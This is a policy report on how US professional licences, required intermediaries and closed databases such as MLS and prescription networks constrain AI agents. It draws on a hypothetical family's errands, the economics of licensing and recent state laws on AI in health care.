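# Professional licences, required intermediaries and closed databases as limits on AI agents

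## What the legal gates are and how an AI agent meets them

Many kinds of work in the United States are open only to people or firms with government permission. The most common form is an occupational licence, which makes it legal to do a defined kind of work for other people. A physician needs one to treat patients, and a barber needs one to cut hair. Some transactions also have to go through a registered firm, and some depend on records that only members of a trade can read. Legislators and professional bodies wrote most of these rules with human outsiders in mind, and the same rules now apply to software that can do part of the work.

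An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts on outside systems with little human direction. OpenAI's Dots are a consumer example. As Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), OpenAI opened them on 2 December 2026 to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

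Researchers disagree about what else the word "agent" should cover. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. Where the system stops to ask a person matters most for licensing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, includes only systems that can do most of a task independently but still rely on the user for critical decisions. Developers build in the stops for those decisions, and the user's answer settles them.

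A gate is a point where an act cannot lawfully or practically go ahead without the permission, signature or data of a legally protected person or body, so the user's approval is not enough. The pharmacy counter is a gate because a pharmacist may not dispense a prescription drug on the customer's word alone. The gatekeeper is whoever can open or close the gate, in this case the pharmacist and, before that, the doctor who wrote the prescription. Users may not anticipate these gates. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

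### Four errands for one family

Suppose a family is leaving a rented flat to buy a house in another state, and gives the errands to an agent that can use email and a web browser.

The parents want to see every house for sale in the new town. The AI agent can find many of them on public websites, but the fuller record is in the multiple listing service (MLS), a regional database of homes for sale that real estate brokers run for themselves. It includes showing instructions and other notes that brokers write for one another. An MLS is a controlled database, meaning a store of records needed for a transaction and open only to approved users on the controller's terms. The MLS and its member brokers are the gatekeepers. The AI agent cannot simply enrol as a member, but a broker who takes the family on as clients can pass listings along.

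The family's old landlord has kept their security deposit. The agent can find the state's rules on deposits and explain them in general terms, but advising this family on what to claim may count as legal work, and speaking for them in court certainly does. US states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, which means doing legal work for others without admission to the bar. A lawyer who takes the case can do this work. The family can also act for themselves. For example, the father can sign and post a letter that the agent drafted, without the landlord having to know who wrote it.

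The daughter's inhaler is running out, and her old prescription has no refills left. Outside a few supervised pilots, the agent can only fill in the renewal request and send it to the clinic. A doctor or another licensed prescriber must then authorise the renewal, and a pharmacist must dispense the drug. Each licence has a scope of practice, the set of acts it allows its holder to perform. A pharmacist's scope usually covers dispensing an inhaler but not deciding that a new patient needs one.

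The family also wants an account at a bank in the new state to pay a deposit on the house. The bank must verify its customer's identity before opening the account, so a parent has to supply proof. The bank also decides whether software may later sign in and move funds. If the parents sell shares to raise the deposit, the order has to go through a broker-dealer, a firm registered to trade securities for customers. A broker-dealer is a required intermediary, meaning a person or firm that a customer must by law use to get a result.

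In all four errands, the agent has to stop and wait however well it does the work, even if it writes a better letter than the lawyer or reads the bank's form more carefully than the parents.

### Three ways a gate can bind

The landlord dispute involves an outright prohibition on giving legal advice without a licence. No technical barrier stops the agent from giving the advice, and the family receives it immediately. Enforcement comes afterwards, if a regulator or an injured customer brings a complaint. A prohibition prevents an act from taking effect only where somebody checks credentials first, as a judge does when a stranger stands up to speak for a tenant.

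The agent may prepare everything for the prescription renewal, but a licensed human must approve it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across organisations, says in its glossary that a system has low autonomy if it pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. A legal approval rule therefore limits an agent's autonomy, whatever the developer intended. The rule reliably prevents unapproved renewals, because the pharmacist will not hand over the drug without approval, but how many errors it catches depends on whether the person approving reads what the agent sent.

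For the listings and the bank's sign-in page, the obstacle is refused access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "action space" for an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can connect to. A refusal shrinks the action space before the agent has done anything. Whoever controls the database or account can refuse access without a statute about AI or a public official, either through contract terms or by blocking automated sign-ins. They may do so for security, for commercial advantage, or for reasons they never state.

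A single errand, such as renewing a prescription, can involve all of these. Prescribing without a licence is prohibited, a renewal needs a prescriber's approval, and the systems that carry electronic prescriptions to pharmacies accept them only from recognised prescribers. Removing one obstacle may change very little. For example, a state that allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions would still have to find pharmacies willing to fill them.

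Occupational licences are only one kind of law that requires human involvement. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, sorts these laws into five groups by the role they reserve for a human. The first group, which includes occupational licences, determines who may act at all. The second requires a person to be present. US freight trains, for example, must carry two crew members, while European countries have gone down to one. The third determines who makes the operative decision, so an AI system may summarise all the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis. The fourth determines who controls the machine, as with the pilot and copilot of an airliner that flies largely on automation. The fifth determines who bears responsibility. For example, corporate officers certify regulatory filings,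 and a broker-dealer must supervise its trading algorithms.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, imagined in the *Wall Street Journal* a society in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. Rinehart replied that a human lawyer still has to file the motion. This slightly overstates the rule, since people may file for themselves, but Rinehart is still right that in many trades, lack of ability is not what holds newcomers back. Requirements for human involvement are also growing. By Rinehart's count, seven states passed laws in the past year that require it in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement, and Rhode Island now requires grocery stores to staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation.

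The essay gives one or two examples of each role but doesn't measure how much work each covers. Train crews and copilots are required by staffing rules that have little to do with the professions. The list also omits refused access, which would fit awkwardly. An MLS that turns away a family's AI agent is excluding an outsider rather than reserving access for humans, because it may supply the same records to the software of an approved member company.

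### Where the power to license comes from

States do most of the licensing in the United States, and the constitutional basis for it is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1889 decision in *Dent v. West Virginia*. A West Virginia statute of 1882 offered three routes into medicine: a diploma from a reputable medical college, ten years of continuous practice in the state, or an examination by the State Board of Health. Dent had practised in Newburg since 1876 and held a diploma from an "eclectic" medical college in Cincinnati, but members of the board decided that the college was not reputable. He kept practising without a certificate, a jury convicted him, and the trial court fined him $50. He argued that the statute had deprived him of his profession, his family's only support, without due process of law.

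The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Field wrote that a state may require whatever qualifications it considers necessary, as long as they are appropriate to the profession and attainable through reasonable study. His reason was that everyone may need a physician but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that a physician has, so patients rely on the licence instead.

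That reasoning applies to AI agents up to a point. A parent today is no better placed to check an agent's advice on a child's dose than a Newburg patient was to check Dent's. But the Court also relied on the fact that Dent had a way to qualify, and noted that he had never sat the examination open to him. An AI system has no examination to sit, and Rinehart calls licensing the strongest form of exclusion because a machine cannot qualify on its own. The statute also exempted doctors with ten years' practice from both the diploma and the examination, so a law meant to guarantee skill did not require the most established practitioners to prove theirs.

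According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation*, 21.6% of employed people, or about 35 million, held a licence in 2025. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8% in legal occupations, compared with 6.4% in computer and mathematical jobs. These averages leave out October, when a government shutdown halted the survey. The Bureau counts only credentials from a government agency as licences. A private certificate in project management, for example, conveys no legal authority to work.

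The 17.3% figure for business and financial operations understates the legal restrictions on finance because it counts workers and omits the gates that apply to firms. For example, a bank needs government permission to take deposits, even if its tellers hold no licences.

*Occupational Licensing Run Wild* (Berliner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2017), a paper for the Federalist Society that argues against much of the licensing system, puts the share of jobs that require a licence at 4 to 5% in the 1950s and at least 25% in 2017. The government survey's figure for 2025 is lower, but it counts people who hold a licence rather than jobs that require one, so the difference does not show that licensing has declined.

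### "There is no AI exception"

California has given the clearest official answer so far on whether these rules apply to AI. The state launched its Business and Consumer Services Agency on 1 July 2026. The agency says it oversees dozens of boards, bureaus and departments in fields including health care, real estate and financial services. Its head, Rohit Chopra, formerly ran the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Rohit Chopra Outlines Enforcement Priorities* (2026), expects the agency to go beyond traditional licensing matters and take up work that federal consumer regulators have cut back.

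On 31 August, Chopra (2026) announced in *Ensuring New Technologies Benefit All Californians* that the agency would examine whether certain uses of new technology amount to practising medicine or another profession without a licence. At an event in New York on 16 November, he said that licensing requirements still apply in fields such as medicine and banking when a business uses AI, and that "There is no AI exception." The agency was considering court action against companies that break state rules. The New York remarks come from a Reuters report, which EconoTimes relayed in *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026). Reuters named no company or specific violation.

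Chopra's statement is an enforcer's position, and a court may read the statutes differently. Few would dispute that a company needs a licence to practise medicine, whatever tools it uses. It is less clear when a chatbot's answer becomes the practice of medicine, and the August post does not define that point. Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, is narrower. According to a notice from the California Board of Psychology, it bars anyone from offering health advice through AI while letting people believe that the advice comes from a licensed professional. A firm could label its chatbot honestly and comply with that law, yet still face the charge of unlicensed practice that Chopra has in mind.

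Other states are moving in the same direction. An attorney analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026) concluded from recent cases that state attorneys general will judge AI under existing legal frameworks, including professional licensing.

In the August post, Chopra defended licences as a source of trust, quality and accountability. Berliner and colleagues think licences mostly produce rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay, earned because entry is restricted. They found that Idaho required 630 days of training or experience from a barber, while Maryland required 280. If the longer requirement leaves Idaho with fewer barbers and more expensive haircuts, the extra income its barbers earn is rent. A lawyer's fee for signing the agent's letter to the landlord could also be rent, or it could pay for catching a mistake that would have lost the family its claim.

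Medicine, law, real estate and finance all raise two questions. Do the legal gates slow AI agents down, when a father can sign the letter himself? Where they do, do they make the agents safer, or only protect the incomes of the people who control access?

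## Theory: when a gate protects the public and when it protects incumbents

The main economic argument for licensing is that buyers often cannot judge what they are buying. George Akerlof gave it a mathematical form in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. Suppose the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer would value it at 1.5 times its quality. Every sale would then benefit both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so every car has the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price drives out the better cars that remain, until no cars are sold. Akerlof listed the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that reduce this uncertainty.

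Kenneth Arrow had applied similar reasoning to medicine in 1963. Patients cannot try a treatment before they buy it, and they know far less about it than the physician does. Arrow saw strict entry requirements as society's way of reducing patients' uncertainty. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland concluded that a minimum standard is most likely to help where buyers care a great deal about quality, demand hardly responds to price, better quality costs little to provide, and few people want a low-quality version. Carl Shapiro added in 1986 that buyers who prize quality gain, while those who would have settled for something cheaper lose.

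Arrow's argument also applies to an AI agent's advice, but software is easier to certify than people in one respect. An examiner has to test every doctor, whereas a test of one version of a model is informative about every copy. A good test is hard to find, however. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think this reveals very little about its ability to practise law, because the exam mostly rewards recall. Human licences may become less informative too. According to *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), licensing rules have no way to express what a credential certifies when the substance of the work did not come from the credential's holder.

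### A third party who can refuse

Licences screen people before they act. A gate can also stop an act already under way, as when a pharmacist refuses to dispense a drug. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) analysed laws that hold private parties liable when they could have disrupted misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The typical examples were lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud.

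Kraakman set four conditions for imposing this duty, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces:

- Practicable penalties fail to deter serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper has too little private incentive to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

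Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper.

Penalties cannot deter an AI agent directly, because a program has no savings or career to lose. A human agent who exceeds their authority, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains, risks a lawsuit from the other party to the deal. Penalties can still deter the company behind an AI agent, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests liability for those who design, deploy and supervise agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that at least one developer has told investors it may face claims "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". Liability is weaker where an agent does something nobody expected, because few legal regimes hold people responsible for acts they could not foresee or control, as Hadfield and Koh note in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). A gate therefore adds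 most where the agent's behaviour is hard to predict. But Kraakman's theory concerns misconduct, and an agent that gets a dose wrong has made a mistake. Similarly, a bank that screens for fraudsters may not notice that an honest customer's agent has entered the wrong amount.

The condition about private incentives often fails in finance, because banks have their own reasons to be careful. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts. Where a gatekeeper already wants to refuse, there is less need for the law to compel it, and the greater danger is that it refuses too much. *Delegation Rights* (2026) warns that platforms may favour their own services and call it security, and proposes that they give logged technical reasons for refusing a certified agent. Writers on private certification disagree about how far to trust private incentives.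 *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* holds that contracts alone should often be enough to make certifiers screen accurately, but *Intermediaries Revisited* points to repeated allegations of laxity, self-dealing and collusion, and to the credit rating agencies' failures in the 2008 financial crisis.

A gate's reliability depends on what the gatekeeper controls. A pharmacist can withhold a drug, but a tenant can post a letter without a lawyer. Zittrain describes a similar problem with file-sharing software. Grokster, a company that distributed it, lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in 2005, but the loss had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software, because newer versions often had no central service to shut down. Competition among gatekeepers can also weaken a gate. Huang observes in a University of Chicago dissertation that wrongdoers can shop around. An agent could send the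 same request to fifty clinics almost as easily as to one.

Getting gatekeepers to look carefully is the hardest condition to meet. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists familiar weaknesses: gatekeepers depend on fees from the clients they monitor, may care more about escaping liability than preventing wrongdoing, and leave gaps when several of them work on one transaction. Liability may not correct this. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) finds that the outside firms that companies hire to check their compliance rarely face litigation, even after enormous failures. AI agents add the problem of the volume of actions to review. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person must approve every AI action, the person will usually approve them without checking, or a less safe competitor will win the business.

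Kraakman distinguishes gatekeepers who are "bouncers", refusing people on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who know the client well enough to monitor complicated behaviour. A bank that blocks all outside software is a bouncer. Blocking costs little at any volume, but it shuts out careful agents along with careless ones. A lawyer who supervises an agent's work on a case is a chaperone and could catch subtler errors, but only by spending time on each client. Tuch cautions that gatekeeper liability in general is worth having only if it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than direct liability alone would, and that this is difficult to establish.

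### Rules that suit the regulated

Milton Friedman accepted that buyers lack information but denied that licensing was the right remedy. *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) distinguishes certification from licensing. Under certification, anyone may do the work, but only people who meet the standard may use the title. Buyers get the information they lack and can still choose someone cheaper who isn't certified. Friedman thought legislatures usually required a licence instead because the trade asked them to. Each barber gains a good deal from keeping rivals out, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. He allowed that the case for licensing is stronger when a mistake hurts people other than the customer, as when an incompetent physician causes an epidemic.

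George Stigler generalised the point in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that an industry typically acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The benefits include control over entry and power over substitutes. Stigler's example of the second was butter producers who want to suppress margarine, and AI agents pose a similar threat to conveyancing lawyers and brokers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes a similar point using Andrew Abbott's sociological theory that occupations defend their territory against rivals, including machines, through credentials and licences. Its model treats licensing as an extra cost of replacing professionals with AI, on top of the visible price difference.

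Capture theory helps to explain why West Virginia excused doctors with ten years' practice from its examination. But a rule that a profession lobbied for can still be useful, because the same requirement may raise the profession's income and prevent deaths. In Leland's model, a minimum standard can benefit buyers, but a profession that sets its own standard is more likely to set it too high than too low.

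### Two predictions that law will slow AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes an extreme version of the capture argument. In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (2023), he writes that AI "is already illegal for most of the economy". He starts from a chart of prices by sector. Televisions, software and phone services have become cheaper and better, while education, health care and housing have become more expensive. He attributes the difference to regulation, cartels and occupational licensing, which keep new technology out of the expensive sectors. As those sectors take up a growing share of spending, he argues, AI affects less and less of the economy, so most jobs are safe however good it gets. *Followup To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* adds that consumer protection rules may begin with good intentions, but incumbents soon hijack them.

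The price chart is weak evidence for this. Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, explain the same pattern mainly through Baumol's cost disease. When factory workers become more productive, their wages rise. Schools and hospitals must then pay more to keep their staff, even if a teacher teaches no more pupils than before, so prices rise with or without a cartel. Helland and Tabarrok also tested whether regulation explains the pattern and, in a passage that Econlib quotes, say that the industries with the largest increases in regulation do not appear to have had the largest price increases.

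Other economists think Helland and Tabarrok understate the government's role. Caplan, in Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, accepts their facts but argues that public spending greatly amplified the effect by raising demand for teachers and doctors. Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, blames subsidised demand together with restricted supply, though he concedes that health spending has risen at the same rate in most developed countries, which one country's laws cannot easily explain. None of these accounts isolates the effect of licensing. They also describe a period when only people could do most of the work. If software can now do some of it, a rule that keeps a person in the process could prolong the cost disease even if regulation did not cause it.

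Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly in high-stakes work, but they think part of the delay protects people. Their example is a tool that the medical records company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had spotted the sepsis first. Errors like this are hard to find before a system is in use, so they regard regulatory "speed limits" on consequential tasks as reasonable. They add that the threat of losing a licence disciplines companies. In their view, the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because its licence was revoked.

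The sepsis case is evidence against both predictions. Hospitals are among the most heavily regulated workplaces in the country, yet they installed the tool, so AI was not illegal there. The physicians' licences did not keep a bad product out, because they determine who may treat patients, not which software a hospital buys. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against regulation that labels a whole field "high-risk", since insurance work, for example, ranges from deciding claims to reading scanned forms. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, grants that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but objects that they use this point to play down AI's overall impact.

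### What changes when the applicant is software

A licensing board that disciplines a careless doctor is dealing with one person's habits. An AI system may run as thousands of copies, and Hadfield and Koh warn that copies tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors do not average out. In an invented case, 10,000 prescription renewals each have a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, about 100 renewals will be wrong, and a total outside the range of 70 to 130 would be very unusual. If every copy instead shares a single flaw that has a 1% chance of existing, there will probably be no errors, but there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 renewals will be wrong. The average is 100 in both cases. Real systems will fall in between. Hadfield and Koh's example of correlated behaviour is the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse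 by automated trading.

Shared errors make a gate more valuable if the people who catch them can report them to somebody who will act. A pharmacist who spots one wrong renewal may have found the flaw behind thousands of others. Shared errors also make it possible to check a sample of acts rather than all of them. But a reviewer who relies on the same model to check its work will probably miss the same error every time.

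A doctor can see a limited number of patients in a day, while an AI system can prepare renewals for a whole state at almost no extra cost per renewal. The reviewer's fee then becomes nearly the entire price, and the reviewer's time limits how many people get the service.

The threat of losing a licence can't make a program careful as it does a doctor, but it can still influence the company, as it did with Cruise. Striking off a doctor ends one practice, whereas withdrawing permission for a model can halt every copy at once, including all the useful work those copies were doing.

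### A test for a single gate

A simple sum brings these arguments together. The net value of a gate, per act, is

h × c × L − k

where h is the chance that the AI agent makes a harmful error, c is the share of those errors that the gate catches, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. The cost, k, is the added price plus the value of acts that no longer happen because of the gate. All the numbers in this table are invented.

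| | Inhaler renewal, doctor approves | Deposit letter, lawyer approves |
|---|---|---|
| h | 2% | 5% |
| c | 50% | 60% |
| L | $20,000 | $1,500 |
| Expected loss avoided (h × c × L) | $200 | $45 |
| k | $40 | $450 |
| Net value per act | +$160 | −$405 |

For the inhaler, k consists of a $30 fee and $10 for lost renewals, assuming that one patient gives up a renewal worth $100 for every ten that go through. For the letter, k consists of the lawyer's $150 fee and $300 for dropped claims, assuming that one tenant drops a claim worth $300 for every letter sent.

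The doctor's approval would be worth its cost even if the doctor caught only a little over 10% of the errors. The lawyer's approval would cost more than it saved even if the lawyer caught every error, because the expected loss from an unchecked letter is only $75. If AI improved enough to bring the agent's error rate on renewals below 0.4%, the doctor's approval would also cost more than it saved.

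A gate can pass this test and still produce rent. If the doctor used the legal monopoly to charge $100 instead of $30, patients would still gain $90 on each renewal. The test measures the effect on customers, so it counts the whole fee as a cost. An economist measuring the effect on society would exclude the rent, because it moves money from one person to another without using up resources. Even if $100 of the lawyer's $150 fee were rent, the letter gate would still produce a net loss of $305 per act.

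Comparisons of states with stricter and looser licensing help to estimate k. Experiments in which professionals check AI output measure c, which can be low. In a 2023 experiment that *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Supervised pilots and records of unlicensed use are the best guide to h. The loss, L, depends largely on whether anyone can undo the act. A tenant can correct a bad letter to a landlord by sending a better one, but a patient who has taken the wrong drug may be permanently harmed.

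## The rules in medicine: who may diagnose, prescribe and see the records

The parents in the moving family want their AI agent to get their daughter a new inhaler. The request must first comply with a state licensing law and a federal drug law, pass through a private message network, and get approval from a pharmacist and an insurer. Any of these five can stop the request, and each leaves a different record.

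### The path of a prescription

State law determines who may prescribe. Tanner (2026) explains in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a renewal needs the same authority as a new prescription, whereas a refill is a repeat supply the prescriber has already authorised. An agent can therefore order refills until they run out, but a licensed prescriber must then decide whether the treatment should continue. The clinic's chart records this under the prescriber's name, so a licensing board can trace the decision to someone it can discipline.

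The patient's condition may have changed since the last prescription. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told a *Newsweek* event that abnormal laboratory results might call for a different dose or for stopping the drug. But in most states a doctor can authorise a year of refills for an ordinary drug in one visit, so the law already allows long gaps between reviews. Where doctors are scarce, patients may struggle to see one when their refills run out, and a child with asthma who has no inhaler is also in danger. Utah is testing supervised AI renewals partly for this reason.

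Section 503(b) of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a prescription for drugs that are "not safe for use except under the supervision of a practitioner licensed by law", and a state cannot waive that requirement. A pharmacy that dispenses one of these drugs without a practitioner's prescription breaks federal law, so pharmacies keep prescriptions on file. The section relies on the states to license practitioners but does not define "practitioner". If a state licensed an AI system to prescribe, pharmacies could not be sure that federal law let them fill its prescriptions. A bill in Congress would amend the section to remove that doubt.

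Countries disagree about which drugs should require a prescription. Australian pharmacists can supply a salbutamol inhaler, the usual treatment for an asthma attack, without one. The United States requires a prescription, which does bring patients back to someone who may notice that they use the inhaler too often, a sign of badly controlled asthma. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised a narrow alternative in December 2024. A manufacturer can apply to sell a drug without a prescription if customers first meet an extra condition, such as passing a questionnaire in an app. Software could then control access to a drug with no practitioner involved.

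Prescribing a controlled drug, such as a stimulant for attention deficit disorder, involves requirements that don't apply to an inhaler. The prescriber must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, which accepts only practitioners whom a state has authorised. To send the prescription electronically, they must prove their identity in advance and sign with two separate factors, such as a password and a fingerprint. An assistant may enter the details, but only the prescriber may sign, and they may not share their signing credentials. The software keeps an audit trail, and state databases record what pharmacies dispense. These rules are meant to keep the drugs away from people who would misuse or resell them. They establish who signed a prescription but are much less effective at ensuring that it made medical sense. During the opioid epidemic, registered doctors ran "pill mills" that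 supplied almost anyone who paid.

Most electronic prescriptions travel through a network run by a private company, Surescripts. The network connects only certified software, and each message carries the prescriber's national identifier. An AI agent cannot join by itself, though a clinic could run one inside its own certified system. Certification makes prescriptions harder to forge, and the network records which system sent each message. But certification also lets one company set the terms for joining a network that prescribers can hardly do without. Federal regulators have accused Surescripts of illegally shutting out rivals.

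Pharmacists must check prescriptions as well as fill them. Since the early 1990s, federal law has made states require pharmacists to look for wrong doses, allergies and dangerous drug combinations in prescriptions for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Most states now apply similar rules to all patients. For controlled drugs, pharmacists also share responsibility for ensuring that the prescription has a legitimate medical purpose. Pharmacies normally record queries and refusals. Pharmacists could catch an agent's mistake that the doctor missed, but they miss many mistakes themselves. In 2016 reporters from the *Chicago Tribune* took prescriptions for dangerous pairs of drugs to 255 pharmacies, and 52% of them dispensed both drugs without a warning.

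The insurer then decides whether to pay. Medicare's drug plans, for example, must reject a claim that lacks a valid identifier for an individual prescriber, and software cannot obtain one. Each claim links the drug, the pharmacy and the prescriber, which helps investigators find fraud. The identifier requirement also means that a state could legalise AI prescribing and still leave patients to pay the full price. Many families could afford that for a cheap generic inhaler, but not for an expensive new drug.

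Most of these checks verify who authorised the drug. A doctor who approves a hundred renewals without reading them passes every identity check, and federal rules require the prescription to name the doctor but not any software that drafted the decision. If one AI system made the same mistake in thousands of renewals, investigators would see prescriptions from many doctors, with nothing on them to show that the same system was involved.

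### Software that diagnoses

An AI system that suggests a diagnosis may also be a medical device. Under federal law, a product, including software, is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Makers of most diagnostic software need the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinician-support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA's current guidance on the scope of that exclusion is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

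Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from instruments.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not "rely primarily" on it, in the statutory phrase that Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes.

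An agent that tells the mother what is wrong with her daughter fails the third condition, because the mother is not a health care professional. An agent that issued the renewal itself would fail the fourth, because nobody would review its reasons. Developers who want to avoid device regulation therefore have a strong incentive to keep a licensed person in the process, regardless of what state law requires. They can also avoid regulation by making no medical claims. A general-purpose chatbot may answer the mother's question without being a device, because its maker did not intend it for diagnosis. But a company that openly builds a diagnostic tool for parents has to prove that the tool works.

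The January 2026 guidance relaxed the third condition. The FDA had treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. It now intends not to enforce the law against such software where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it leaves undefined. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), many people thought the stricter position went beyond what Congress intended, but the agency has kept its reading of the statute and changed only its enforcement. The FDA could therefore resume stricter enforcement without a new law. Under the guidance, software also no longer fails the third condition because it supports time-critical decisions. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* points out that the FDA had defended some of its earlier positions only a year before, when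 it rejected a petition to change them.

Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* gives an example of which software is now regulated as a medical device. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can avoid regulation as a device. It becomes a regulated device if it adds unvalidated inputs or predicts an imminent event. This distinction partly reflects the danger, since a doctor has less time to question a warning about the next hour than one about the next decade.

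Medical device law does not always require human review. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. Its developer had tested it on patients in primary care clinics. The authorisation allowed the company to sell the system for that purpose but did not license the software to practise medicine, and state law still governs how clinics may use it.

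### Bans, titles and human review

State legislatures took up more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, according to figures Tanner reports from the consultancy Manatt Health. By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states. The laws most relevant to licensing keep AI out of therapy, stop it from claiming professional status, or require a person to review its work. The examples below draw on Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), published by an app company; the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025); and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026).

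| Type | Law | Operative words | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy ban | Illinois HB 1806 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, "including through the use of internet-based artificial intelligence" | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Therapy ban | Nevada AB 406 | No AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person did it | Up to $15,000 per violation |
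| Professional claims | Tennessee SB 1580 | Companies may not claim that their AI "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" | $5,000 per violation |
| Human review | Texas SB 815 | Insurers' reviewers may not use an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" | State insurance commissioner may audit |
| Human review | California AB 1979 | Clinics may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed person | Licensing boards, which can seek injunctions |

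In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee's law covers only what a company claims about its product, so "ban" is too strong a word for it. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are AI, and their suppliers may not sell what users type.

The Illinois law also restricts licensed therapists. They may use AI for notes, scheduling and treatment plans that a professional reviews, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. The American Medical Association notes that the law does not apply to physicians. A psychiatrist may therefore be free to use a tool that a psychologist may not, although the risk to the patient is the same. The exemption looks more like the result of negotiations between professions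 than a safety rule.

California nearly enacted a similar law. SB 903 borrowed the Illinois act's name but was milder, because it would have allowed AI to detect emotions or recommend treatment if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. The enrolled text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) would also have let AI talk to patients therapeutically without that approval if the FDA had cleared the tool for that use and it met federal privacy rules. The bill passed its final votes 74–1 in the Assembly and 40–0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the restrictions were too broad and would have required professionals to approve routine screening decisions directly.

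*California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, presents the arguments for SB 903. Clinicians warned that chatbots miss tone and eye contact, recommend the wrong treatment and encourage over-reliance. The bill's sponsors were associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health agencies, and a health workers' union. Their members know these dangers well, but would also gain from less competition. The senator's office also says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. If a ban removes products sold as therapy, some of those people may turn to general chatbots that aren't sold as therapy and have no features designed for a crisis.

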